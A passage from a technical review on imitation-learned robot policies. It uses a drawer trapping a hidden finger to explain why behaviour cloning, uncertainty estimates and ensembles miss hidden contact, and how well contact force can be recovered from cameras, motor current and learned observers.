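Recorded demonstrations alone don't generally solve this. Ortega and colleagues' training method lets the model act and then asks the expert, who knows the hidden fact, what the right action would have been. A recording doesn't contain that answer once the model has acted differently from the demonstrator. Using another recording that contains the model's action doesn't work either, because the hidden fact may have been different there. The problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) presents a more optimistic view of the effort required. It proposes learning most of the task from recordings, then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of training on the correct distribution.

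Extra assumptions can also help. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use only fixed demonstrations, but distinguish what the expert knew from noise that affected the expert's actions without the expert knowing. They can remove the bias this noise causes if it adds to the action and its influence ends within a known time. Their method aims to learn the expert's average action given the whole history, which is still an average over the hidden variable. However, if the history shows a stalled drawer, that average can move much closer to stopping.

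### Practice, memory and injuries

Some robots have learned well from teachers with better information, which seems at odds with the strict conditions for imitation. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains this by what a learner can find out during a task. In the paper's setting, the hidden variable stays the same throughout an attempt and affects what happens, so a learner with memory can gradually identify it. The learner also practises in the environment, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes.

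One way to practise is DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches. Swamy and colleagues tested this on simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew. Giving behaviour cloning the last five time steps made it perform worse, but DAgger could use the same history to predict the expert's actions better. In their version of the slot-machine game, cloning could pick one of five machines at random and stay with it for 2,000 rounds, while the learner that had practised matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative.

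For methods like DAgger, they prove that the long-run gap in average score between expert and learner is at most

ε × H

where ε is the learner's remaining error during practice and H is the recoverability constant, which limits the total cost of a single mistake if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If H is modest and ε shrinks to zero, the learner eventually does as well as the expert on average. Swamy and colleagues state openly that this standard doesn't penalise early mistakes.

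That standard works well for running at the right speed but poorly for injury. Consider a ten-minute task with 15 decisions a second, or 9,000 decisions. If crushing a finger takes 1 point off the score at one decision, the average score falls by about 0.0001, and by less in a longer task. The policy would still count as equal to the expert. If the score drops at every step after the injury, because the finger stays injured, the average does reflect the harm. But then the expert can't recover from the mistake, H grows with the task's length, and the bound guarantees little.

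*Of Moments and Matching* (2021), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes this kind of problem. In an example called Cliff, one wrong step puts the learner in a state it can never leave. To keep the average loss steady on such problems, the learner must make mistakes half as often when the task is twice as long. A serious injury is like Cliff because an expert who takes over can release the finger but can't heal it.

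With light contact, however, an expert who takes over can back the arm off before it does any harm. So the reply from Swamy and colleagues can hold for the drawer if the policy identifies the blockage before the force becomes harmful. In the table above, a policy that treats its pushes as interventions needs three stalled frames, or 0.2 seconds, to reach 99%. During that time the force on the finger is a steady 10 newtons if commands start from the arm's measured position, and up to 30 if each command adds to the previous target. If the policy runs half-second chunks with accumulating targets, the force reaches about 70 newtons before the next observation can affect the arm's motion. Because the policy detects the finger by pressing on it, whether practice and memory are enough depends partly on the controller.

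The practice also has to include drawers blocked by a finger, for which a developer should use a rubber finger or a simulator rather than a real one. Weihs and colleagues' training method fits this approach. The learner imitates the teacher where its own inputs are enough to reproduce the teacher's action, and elsewhere it learns by trial and error with a reward. For the drawer, the reward would have to penalise pressing on the finger, so the developer would need to measure contact during practice even if the finished robot had no force sensor.

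In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a standard better suited to permanent harm than an average. They calculate the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding it at each step, and they require the total risk beyond that of a human mentor to approach zero. If one closing in 100 involves a finger and the policy pushes with probability 0.99 each time, it acts correctly in about 98% of closings, but over 100 closings it has a 63% chance of pushing on at least one finger.

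Their learner meets this standard by asking the mentor what to do, less and less often. It assumes that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The learner in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which builds on the same idea, acts alone when the current state is close to one it has already asked about and otherwise asks for help. A hidden finger breaks the assumption because the inputs for the free and the blocked drawer are identical, yet a mentor who can feel the drawer would push the free one and stop at the blocked one. After asking about a few free drawers, the robot would treat the blocked one as familiar and push without asking.

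## Why the policy's uncertainty estimate stays low

Standard measures of the policy's uncertainty stay low even when pushing would injure the finger, because the policy's inputs match those from ordinary closings, in which demonstrators almost always pushed. A robot that stops or calls a person only when measured uncertainty is high would therefore still push.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is how much the correct output can still vary given the model's inputs, however much data the model learns from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or a poorly fitted model, and more data can reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines the aleatoric part as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome Y given the inputs x, and the epistemic part as all remaining uncertainty.

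Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the observer has measured. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a fair die. For an observer with no measurements, all the uncertainty about the next roll is aleatoric. An observer who could measure the die's starting position and every movement would have no aleatoric uncertainty, because the result would follow from physics. Likewise, in the trapped-finger example, the demonstrator's rare decision to stop looks random given only an image and a pose, but is predictable when a force reading is added.

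Aleatoric uncertainty is often called irreducible. Gruber and colleagues warn that this word leads people to focus on the number of examples rather than on what to record. A million more demonstrations without force data would not change the drawer's aleatoric uncertainty, but one wrist sensor could remove most of it.

### The variance at the drawer

Let Z be a hidden variable, such as whether a finger is in the way. Gruber and colleagues split the variance that remains without Z into two parts:

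Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | x, Z) ] + E[ bias(x, Z)² ]

The averages run over the values of Z that occur with input x. The first part is the spread that would remain if the model had Z as an input. The second part comes from leaving Z out. In it, bias(x, z) is the difference between the right prediction for a particular z and the prediction from x alone.

For the drawer, let Y be 1 for a push and 0 for a stop. The policy's prediction is 0.99 in both cases.

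| Drawer | Share of demonstrations | Demonstrator's action | Variance given the drawer's state | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001 |
| Blocked | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | (0 − 0.99)² = 0.9801 |

The first part of the formula is zero because the demonstrator always pushes a free drawer and always stops at a blocked one. The second part is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. A perfectly trained policy would therefore have a variance of 0.0099 at this drawer, while the maximum for a yes-or-no action is 0.25. When the drawer is blocked, the squared error is 0.98, about 99 times the variance.

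The figure of 0.0099 is correct as an average over all the drawers that look like this one. The policy is also well calibrated, since it gives a push a probability of 99% and demonstrators pushed 99 times in 100. But calibration only means that the probabilities match how often things happen overall, so the policy can still be wrong every time a finger is in the way.

All of the error here is bias, but the policy can also misjudge how variable people's actions are. Gruber and colleagues show that Var(Y | x) can be smaller than the true variance for some values of Z. In the earlier, milder case, demonstrators push in 10% of the frames where the drawer is blocked, so the variance of their actions there is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The policy's variance is 0.991 × 0.009, or about 0.009. The policy therefore underestimates the variance about tenfold at blocked drawers and overestimates it at free ones,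 where everybody pushes.

Giving the policy an extra output for its own uncertainty doesn't change the result. *LM-X* (2026) does this for a flow-matching VLA. Alongside the predicted direction v, the network outputs a number ρ, and training minimises the average of

½ e^(−ρ) (v − u)² + ½ ρ

where u is the correct direction. A large ρ reduces the penalty for errors but has a cost of its own, so the best choice is the one that makes e^ρ equal to the average squared error for that input. If a developer used the same loss for the push-or-stop decision, the network would learn a variance of 0.0099, the same average as before. *LM-X* itself cautions that the estimate does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety on unfamiliar inputs.

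### Why several policies agree

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. Such a group is called an ensemble. The copies start from different random weights or receive the data in a different order, so they tend to differ where the data leave room for different answers. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, write the epistemic part as

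epistemic uncertainty = H[average prediction] − average of H[each prediction]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If every copy makes the same prediction, the two terms are equal and the result is zero.

At the drawer, every well-trained copy learns a probability of about 0.99 because all the copies train on the same recordings, which contain no force data. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, describe a similar case in which ten image classifiers all give a label a probability of 0.3. There is little epistemic uncertainty because their estimates match.

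A larger force-blind dataset makes the copies agree more closely on pushing. Suppose each copy learned the probability by counting over its own random set of n demonstrations. The standard deviation of the copies' estimates would then be √(0.0099/n), which is about 0.01 for 100 demonstrations and 0.001 for 10,000.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) expresses an ensemble's total uncertainty as the disagreement between its members plus their average individual uncertainty. Both parts are small in the drawer example. The paper's experiments also cast doubt on disagreement as a separate warning signal. Ensembles of image classifiers disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but the difference nearly vanished among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. Robot policies may behave differently, and some of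 the VLA results below are more favorable to ensembles.

Adding a force sensor would probably raise an ensemble's uncertainty at a blocked drawer. Fakour and colleagues explain that adding an input can lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the same examples are spread over a larger space with more gaps. A force reading distinguishes the blocked drawer from the 99 free ones, but the policy has only one example of it. Copies of the policy trained on so little data could easily disagree about what to do, and the robot could be set to stop when they do.

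### A shift that no function of the inputs can detect

Suppose the robot moves to the nursery where one in five closings traps a finger, and everything it sees and measures before contact stays the same. The distribution of inputs is then unchanged, P_train(x) = P_use(x), but the distribution of the hidden variable given the inputs, P(z | x), has changed.

Let g(x) be any uncertainty score computed from the inputs, with an alarm when it exceeds a threshold c. The probability of an alarm in use is the total probability of all the inputs that trigger one:

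P_use( g(X) > c ) = ∫ 1[g(x) > c] P_use(x) dx

= ∫ 1[g(x) > c] P_train(x) dx

= P_train( g(X) > c )

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second line follows because the two input distributions are equal. The alarm therefore goes off exactly as often in the nursery as in training, for every score and every threshold.

The proof doesn't depend on how g works, so g could be a large network, an ensemble or a measure of distance from the training data, and x could be a whole sequence of images and poses. If the score also uses random numbers, they can count as part of x. The policy's average squared error in the nursery rises to 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.9801, or about 0.196, which is about 20 times the unchanged variance of 0.0099.

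If free and blocked drawers produce the same inputs before contact, an alarm is equally likely for both during any single closing. If a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary closings trigger an alarm, 5% of closings on a hidden finger will also trigger one. To do better, the robot needs information that isn't in x, such as a force reading, a camera view from inside the cabinet or a report that somebody got hurt.

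This argument has a limit, because contact soon changes what the robot sees and measures. Once the finger stops the drawer, the arm's speed drops, the images stop changing, and the person may cry out or step into view. The inputs then no longer match the training distribution, and a monitor with a few frames of history can detect the difference. A score that uses one still image and one pose may still miss it. The proof therefore covers only the approach and the first moments of contact, but the force on the finger can reach 50 newtons within a third of a second if each command adds to the previous target, as in the earlier calculation.

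### When the policy does hesitate

Missing force data can also raise a policy's uncertainty estimate, if the recordings conflict enough. The table compares four sets of recordings of the same drawer. In the last column, stopping counts as the right action when the drawer is blocked.

| Recordings | Probability of pushing | Policy's variance | Squared error when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the drawers blocked | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
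| One in 100 blocked, three-second stop counted frame by frame | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| One in 100 blocked, one decision per demonstration | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Stops filtered out, or demonstrators who couldn't feel the finger | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the policy's variance accurately indicates its error. A policy that samples its actions at random would visibly waver in front of the drawer, and a developer who noticed this might look for the missing signal. The last row is the most worrying, because a remote operator who continues regardless leaves no disagreement in the data. The confidence of a force-blind policy therefore depends on how often contact went wrong in the recordings, whether the demonstrators could feel it, and whether the developer kept the pauses.

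The policy is just as uncertain at a free drawer as at a blocked one, by the argument above, so the robot can't use that uncertainty to identify the blocked drawer. With the first set of recordings, a rule to stop whenever the variance exceeds 0.2 would stop the robot at every drawer. Stopping could still be worthwhile if the robot then asked someone to look behind the drawer front.

The policy's uncertainty estimate is also hard to interpret because good demonstrators vary for harmless reasons. An even split between two routes round a cup produces as much spread in the sampled actions as an even split between pushing a drawer and stopping. *LM-X* notes that, in flow-matching policies, this spread doesn't by itself distinguish several valid ways of doing a task from unpredictable control. A developer who raises the alarm threshold to allow for both routes round the cup may also silence the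 warning at the drawer.

### Uncertainty estimates tested on VLAs

Researchers have tested several uncertainty estimates on VLAs since 2025. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes that many use the entropy and likelihood scores used for language models, because ensembles are often impractical for models this large. Most of the newer methods are designed to give the benefit of an ensemble with less computation.

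Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make slightly altered copies of one trained policy. To selected weight matrices W in the network they add

ΔW = (σ / √d) A Bᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to W, and σ sets the strength of the change. The narrow matrices keep the cost down. The original policy and four altered copies each predict a chunk of actions from the same observation and the same starting noise. The variance between their predictions, averaged over the last five chunks, is the uncertainty score. Only the original policy moves the robot.

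Lee and Har set the alarm threshold from 50 successful runs per group of tasks, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of normal successful runs. They then ran the VLA π0.5 6,000 times in simulation with changes to the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The perturbation method averaged 0.866. Sampling several actions from the unaltered policy and measuring their variance gave 0.814 and did worse than perturbation in all 12 groups of tests.

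The case for perturbing weights is weaker against another baseline, the entropy of the sampled gripper positions. This baseline averaged 0.843 and beat the perturbation method in six of the 12 groups, even though it also uses only the unaltered policy. The absolute numbers may also overstate how well every method performs, because a run's score is its maximum over time. Failed runs tend to last until the time limit, which gives them more chances to reach a high value.

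Lee and Har tested a real robot arm that put a cup in a box, replacing the green cup used in training with a black one. Over 50 runs, perturbation reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.948 for a learned anomaly score. The AUROC also depended on the perturbation strength, σ. In a separate set of 30 runs with the green cup, it was 0.75 at σ = 0.1 but 0.40, worse than chance, at σ = 0.3.

Römer and colleagues use an ensemble of separate policies, usually two. Their uncertainty score adds up the squared differences between the directions that the two networks predict during flow matching, giving later steps more weight. They derive it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If both networks have learned to push with probability 0.99, their directions match and the score is zero.

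Across two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks, this score had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best competing method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On the real tasks, an ensemble of four policies raised the figure from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds to each decision, compared with 89 for an ensemble of two. A version that used less computation, by perturbing the weights of a single policy, had 68%.

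In one of the real-world tasks, the robot had to put a toy brick in a drawer and close it. Römer and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by adding background objects that the cameras could see, such as fruit or a pan. The researchers did not block the drawer. They acknowledge that some scenes may "look simple" but be hard for the policy, for example because of complex contact dynamics.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second policy. It compares the policy's internal representation of the current observation with its representations of the training observations. The score is near 0 for observations close to the training data and rises to 1 for those far from it. On a small VLA, one version took 0.8 minutes of computing to score 500 starting situations, compared with 38.8 minutes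 for the two-policy score from Römer and colleagues. The calculation doesn't use the demonstrated actions, so disagreement among demonstrators doesn't affect the score. A drawer that appears in many recordings gets a low score even if half of the demonstrators stopped.

A simple control in the same study suggests that these scores mostly measure how many training demonstrations each task had. Keller and colleagues ranked ten tasks by uncertainty and compared the ranking with the policy's success rates. The rank correlations were 0.77 and 0.75 for their two versions and 0.75 for the two-policy score, while counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Within a task, the scores were much less useful. After ten rounds of extra training, the AUROC for predicting failure from the starting observation was 0.61 and 0.57 for their two versions and 0.55 for the two-policy score. About 44% of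 the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same starting situation, which no score based on the starting observation can predict.

Keller and colleagues also blacked out the wrist image, and both their method and the two-policy score detected this perfectly (AUROC 1.00). This result is encouraging for robots that lose a camera in use, but the detection works because the policy was trained on normal wrist images. A policy trained without force signals has no normal force readings to compare against, so the same approach can't detect that they are missing. Even a policy trained with force signals might give no warning if the sensor failed and output zeros, because those readings look like free motion.

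### Confidence in an action and confidence in the result

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether a VLA's confidence matches its chance of success. They studied four VLAs that choose each action from a list of discrete options, called tokens, and measured confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens. For each group of simulated tasks, they ran 500 trials and measured the gap between confidence and success rate.

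Two methods that need few extra resources reduced calibration error without changing what the robot does. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the error by up to about 40%. Correcting the confidence separately for each direction of movement, using trials with known outcomes, cut it by almost 20% in some cases.

Calibration was best about halfway through a task and often got worse towards the end. Zollo and Zemel explain that after an irreversible failure, a policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement. If a robot is pressing on a finger, its next movement may be a very familiar push, even though the closing has already gone wrong.

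*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) argues that calibrating individual actions is not enough to predict whether a run will succeed, and that the calibration needs success labels. It treats the prediction as an estimate of the final result, updated during the run. This could help after contact, because runs in which the drawer stalls would be labeled as failures. Before contact, even the best estimate for the drawer is a 99% chance of success. The labels would also have to count a run as a failure if someone is injured, even if the drawer closes.

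None of the evaluations by Lee and Har, Römer and colleagues, Keller and colleagues, or Zollo and Zemel tested a hidden contact state. The first three teams changed things that appear in the policy's inputs, such as the camera view, the objects, the wording of the instruction or the reported pose of the arm. Zollo and Zemel worked entirely in simulation, mostly under conditions like those in training, and list unexpected physical interactions among the factors their simulator doesn't reproduce. These results therefore provide evidence about unfamiliar scenes, but little about familiar scenes with a finger behind the drawer front.

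A direct test would need only a drawer and a rubber block. The researcher would run the same drawer-closing motion with and without the block, hidden from every camera, and compare the scores before and after contact. If the inputs match, the AUROC before contact should be 0.5 for every method described here. How far and how quickly it then rises would depend on how much of the contact force shows up in the images and the arm's own measurements.

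## How much contact force can be recovered from images and motors

A policy can do without a force sensor if its other inputs reveal the force. Camera images often show that the gripper has touched something, but rarely how hard it is pressing. Motor current is a better guide because a motor draws more current when something resists it, although friction and the arm's weight also affect the reading.

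### Why the same motion fits different forces

A camera records motion, and motion depends only on the net force. For a drawer of mass m with acceleration a,

F_push − F_resist = m × a

At a steady speed, acceleration is zero and the push equals the resistance. A smooth drawer with 2 newtons of friction and a sticky one with 12 can therefore close along the same path at the same speed. A drawer that a finger has stopped also has zero acceleration, and it looks much the same whether it is pushed with 10 newtons or 50. Tristram and colleagues give the example of a fridge and a cabinet, whose doors swing along similar paths but need different pulls.

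Grip force is ambiguous too, because when two fingers squeeze a rigid block from opposite sides, their forces cancel out and squeezing harder doesn't move the block. *DexCanvas* (2025) notes that contacts with identical geometry can carry very different forces. *Force Map* (2023), which trained a network to predict rough contact forces from a single image, acknowledges that vision isn't always enough to predict them correctly.

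Extra knowledge can resolve some of this. *HOForce* (2026) recovers fingertip forces from video with depth, but it needs the object's shape, weight and friction. A household robot is unlikely to know a drawer's friction, and even less likely to know that a finger is behind the drawer front. Force can also be estimated by filming something that bends. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026), a wrist camera films a soft gripper, and a network estimates the force from how far the gripper has bent. A stiff gripper has no comparable bending for the camera to measure.

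### What pretrained models extract from video

Large vision models might have learned subtler cues to force. To find out, Tristram and colleagues froze the models they examined, so that none of the weights could change, and trained a very small readout on each model's internal features. At time t, the readout gives every image patch k a score and keeps the highest:

estimate_t = max_k ( w · z_t,k + b )

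Here z is the model's list of features for that patch, and w and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. The estimate is then rescaled to newtons. If this simple readout works, the model's features already contain the force in an easily accessible form. Training used 724 clips from the Hoi! dataset of drawers, doors and cabinets and 7,241 from the robot dataset RH20T, each 8.5 seconds long. The Hoi! evaluation used rooms that were not in the training data.

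The study separates three abilities. Detecting contact means giving higher estimates when the force is at least 2 newtons, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Tracking is the correlation r between estimated and measured force within one contact. Magnitude is

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − estimated)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the mean contact force, and a negative value means they are worse.

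The table shows some of the results. The Hoi! columns use the gripper camera, which gave better tracking than the person's viewpoint for every model.

| Model | Type | Detecting contact, Hoi! (AUROC) | Tracking, Hoi! (r) | Magnitude, Hoi! (R²) | Tracking, RH20T (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | video | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | single image | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | video generator | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.18 |
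| DreamZero | Wan 2.1 14B with robot training | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| π0 | VLA | 0.86 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| OpenVLA | VLA | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.06 | not tested |

All the models detected contact better than chance, even those that process one image at a time. Estimating the strength of the contact force was much harder. On Hoi!, 13 of the 16 model versions in the main comparison did worse than always guessing the mean force, and all 16 did with images from the person's viewpoint. V-JEPA had the best result, an R² of 0.17, but its typical error was only about 9% smaller than from always guessing the mean. On RH20T, V-JEPA reached an R² of 0.13 and every other model stayed below 0.1.

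Contact detection doesn't help much with the drawer, because the gripper touches the drawer front whether or not a finger is behind it. The robot needs an estimate of how hard it is pushing while nothing moves, and the models did badly at this. In one Hoi! clip of a sustained push that reached 19.6 newtons, no model's estimate exceeded 7 newtons. Part of the tracking correlation comes from the moments when contact starts and ends. When only frames with at least 2 newtons of force were counted, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.13 for DINOv3 and from 0.53 to 0.27 for V-JEPA.

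The simplicity of the readout doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Tristram and colleagues rescaled each model's estimates to fit the test data as well as possible, and R² still didn't exceed 0.19. They also trained a larger readout, with about 4.3 million parameters, on five of the image and video models. With images from the person's viewpoint, it raised V-JEPA's R² from −0.14 to 0.07, while R² for the others stayed negative.

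Robot training didn't reliably help either. The study compared four robot-trained models with the models they were built on, and three showed no measurable difference. The fourth, DreamZero, tracked force better than its base model, Wan, on Hoi! but not on RH20T. Tristram and colleagues suggest that VLAs do poorly partly because a network can imitate a demonstrated motion without representing the force behind it.

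Training on measured forces worked better. Tristram and colleagues adapted V-JEPA to the RH20T force readings, which raised its correlation on that dataset from 0.19 to 0.33 and its R² from 0.10 to 0.23. On Hoi!, without retraining, the adapted model raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.21. The predicted magnitudes were still far off, partly because the two datasets use different sensors and robots. A developer could therefore use this approach to learn roughly when force rises and falls, but would still need force measurements from their own setup to estimate the amount of force accurately.

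General-purpose chatbots do no better. Given 16 frames of a contact and asked for the peak force, GPT-6 Astra ranked the contacts fairly well (r = 0.46), but its average error was 11.2 newtons. Claude Fable 5.1 had an average error of 5.7 newtons but could barely distinguish forceful contacts from gentle ones (r = 0.09). For comparison, always answering with the median peak force from the training data gives an average error of 6.7 newtons.

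None of the robot models in this study received joint readings, which could have helped. *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning* (2020) compared networks that used images, robot state or both. The image-only network was sensitive to a change in viewpoint, and networks with robot state were sensitive to a change in working height. Using both gave the best accuracy with an unfamiliar tool, but robot state alone was best on an unfamiliar material.

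### Distilling force into the policy

Some developers use a force sensor during training and remove it afterwards. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FD-VLA*, do this in three steps:

1. During training, a small network turns each reading from the robot's force sensor into a list of numbers, the actual force token.
2. A second module predicts that token from the camera images and the robot's state. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual tokens, along with errors in the robot's actions.
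3. When the robot runs, the policy receives only the predicted token, so it no longer needs the sensor.

The team trained the policy on 50 demonstrations per task and tested it on inserting a plug, wiping a whiteboard and pressing an emergency button. It succeeded in 55 of 90 trials, compared with 21 for the same base model without force. When the new module received the measured force instead, the policy succeeded in 46 trials. The team attributes this to noise in the raw readings, but chance could plausibly explain the nine-trial gap. The team also didn't test the module without force labels, so some of the gain over the base model may come from the extra processing. They don't report the force error in newtons.

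Distillation can teach a policy to use visible signs of force that it would otherwise ignore. It can't add information, because the module calculates the predicted token only from the images and the robot's state. If those inputs are the same for a free and a blocked drawer, so is the token. The squared penalty also causes averaging, as in behaviour cloning. If 99 free drawers resist with 3 newtons and one blocked drawer resists with 10, and the inputs are the same for all of them, a module that predicted newtons directly would predict 3.07 for every drawer.

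Force distillation does not always remove the need for a force sensor. *ForceLDM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to anticipate future forces, but the policy still needs current force readings when it runs.

### Estimating force from the motors

Motor current is an additional measurement, so it can distinguish drawers that look the same. The torque of an electric motor, meaning its turning force, is roughly proportional to its current. Subtracting the torque the arm needs for its own motion leaves the torque from outside:

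τ_outside = K × I − τ_free

K is the motor's torque constant, I is the current, and τ_free covers the arm's inertia, weight and friction. The software also needs the arm's geometry to turn torque into force. A 10-newton push half a metre from a joint's axis produces 5 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. A torque error of 0.5 Nm at that joint would therefore produce a force error of 1 newton for a push at half a metre, but 5 newtons at 10 centimetres. A push straight toward the axis produces no torque at that joint, so the software has to detect it from the torques at other joints.

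The hard part is calculating τ_free. Accelerating 5 kilograms at 2 m/s² takes 10 newtons, and *Zero Wrench Control via Wrench Disturbance Observer for Learning-free Peg-in-hole Assembly* (2026) warns that an estimator that ignores the arm's dynamics will count this inertial force as outside contact. A common remedy is a momentum observer, which predicts how the arm's momentum should change given the motor torques and gravity, and attributes any unexplained change to an outside force. This avoids measuring acceleration, which is usually noisy.

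*Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (Chen, Pan and Toker, 2026) compared a momentum observer with a force sensor while a Franka arm wiped a bowl and a person sometimes pushed the arm. The observer's typical (root-mean-square) error was 7.5 newtons and its largest was 12.3. Its force estimate varied with the arm's posture even when the arm moved in a circle without touching anything. A small neural network that corrected for posture and joint speed reduced the typical error to 0.73 newtons and the largest to 1.9.

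The correction network was trained only on target forces of 0 to 4 newtons, so its accuracy at higher forces is uncertain. The person's pushes on the arm also disturbed the estimate of force at the tool. During one push, the error of a network that used all of the joint motion rose to 2.0 newtons. Chen and colleagues reduced the error to 0.80 newtons by giving the network only the part of the motion that moves the tool.

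Less accurate force estimates can still be useful. In *Minimalist Compliance Control*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate external force from motor current or voltage, without a force sensor or learned model. They report that the estimates are accurate enough to make robots yield to contact. But *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026), in which a person guides the arm by hand, warns that model errors strongly affect the force estimate and that using it in contact with people requires special care.

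### Learned estimates for cheap arms

*FACTR 2* (2026) replaces the hand-built model of the arm with a neural network. The robot first moves for ten minutes without touching anything, so all of its motor torque is τ_free. The network learns to predict that torque from the last 50 readings of joint position, joint speed and tracking error, which is the gap between commanded and actual position. Training takes about a minute. While the robot is working, the software subtracts the network's prediction from the measured motor torque.

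The table gives the average error per joint. The Franka costs about $30,000 and has built-in torque sensors, whose readings served as the reference during contact. The Piper costs about $2,500 and has none.

| Method | Franka, in contact | Franka, moving freely | Piper, moving freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct subtraction, hand-built model | 4.40 Nm | 2.46 Nm | 0.435 Nm |
| Momentum observer | 1.47 Nm | 2.43 Nm | 0.248 Nm |
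| *FACTR 2* | 0.55 Nm | 0.41 Nm | 0.018 Nm |
| Built-in torque sensors | reference | 0.45 Nm | none fitted |

The Piper's excellent figure shows only that the estimate stays near zero when nothing touches the arm. The project did not compare the Piper's estimates with a force sensor during contact, where error can rise even as free-motion error falls. With a different type of network on the Franka, adding joint speed and tracking error to the position readings cut the free-motion error from 1.62 to 0.43 Nm but raised the contact error from 0.84 to 1.62 Nm. This is probably because a blocked arm has a large tracking error, which the network has learned from free motion to associate with large motor torques. It therefore subtracts part of the contact torque as if the arm needed it to move freely. The final network avoids most of this problem on the Franka, but nobody knows how well it does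 so on the Piper.

*FACTR 2* lists backlash, friction and temperature among the effects that can corrupt force estimates based on a hand-built model. The paper's network learns some of these effects but may need retraining for each arm. If the training motion used an empty gripper, the network's estimate of outside force also includes the weight of any held object, so a one-kilogram tool would appear as a downward pull of about 10 newtons.

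Even so, the estimate improved both demonstrations and policies. In a study with 20 people, operators who felt the estimated force through the controls used less force on a wiping task than those without feedback, and did about as well as those who felt the built-in sensors' readings. This partly addresses the problem of demonstrators who can't feel contact. In a separate policy test, the score for inserting parts rose from 0.22 without force information to 0.43 with raw motor current and 0.57 with the estimate.

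### What a wrong estimate does

Suppose the robot should stop closing the drawer when the estimated resistance reaches 6 newtons, and a free drawer resists with 3 newtons. If the estimate is 7.5 newtons too low, a force of 10 newtons on a finger registers as 2.5, and the robot keeps pushing. If its commands accumulate, it stops only when the true force reaches 13.5 newtons. If the estimate is 7.5 newtons too high, the robot stops even when the drawer is free, and the developer may respond by raising the threshold. An error caused by the arm's posture recurs whenever the arm is in that posture, so averaging more readings won't remove it.

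A force controller can turn the same error into a harder push. The force part of Chen and colleagues' controller commands

F_command = F_target − 3 × (F_estimated − F_target)

plus a small damping term. If the arm applies exactly the commanded force and the estimate is too low by b, solving for the true force gives F_target + 0.75b. With the uncorrected observer's typical error of 7.5 newtons, a 4-newton wipe would become a press of about 9.6 newtons.

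Estimates from images tend to be dangerous because they underestimate large forces. The readouts in Tristram and colleagues' study had little information about the force, so their estimates mostly stayed too close to typical values. Measured forces in RH20T reached 557 newtons, but no estimate exceeded 56, so a 100-newton limit applied to those estimates would never have stopped the robot.

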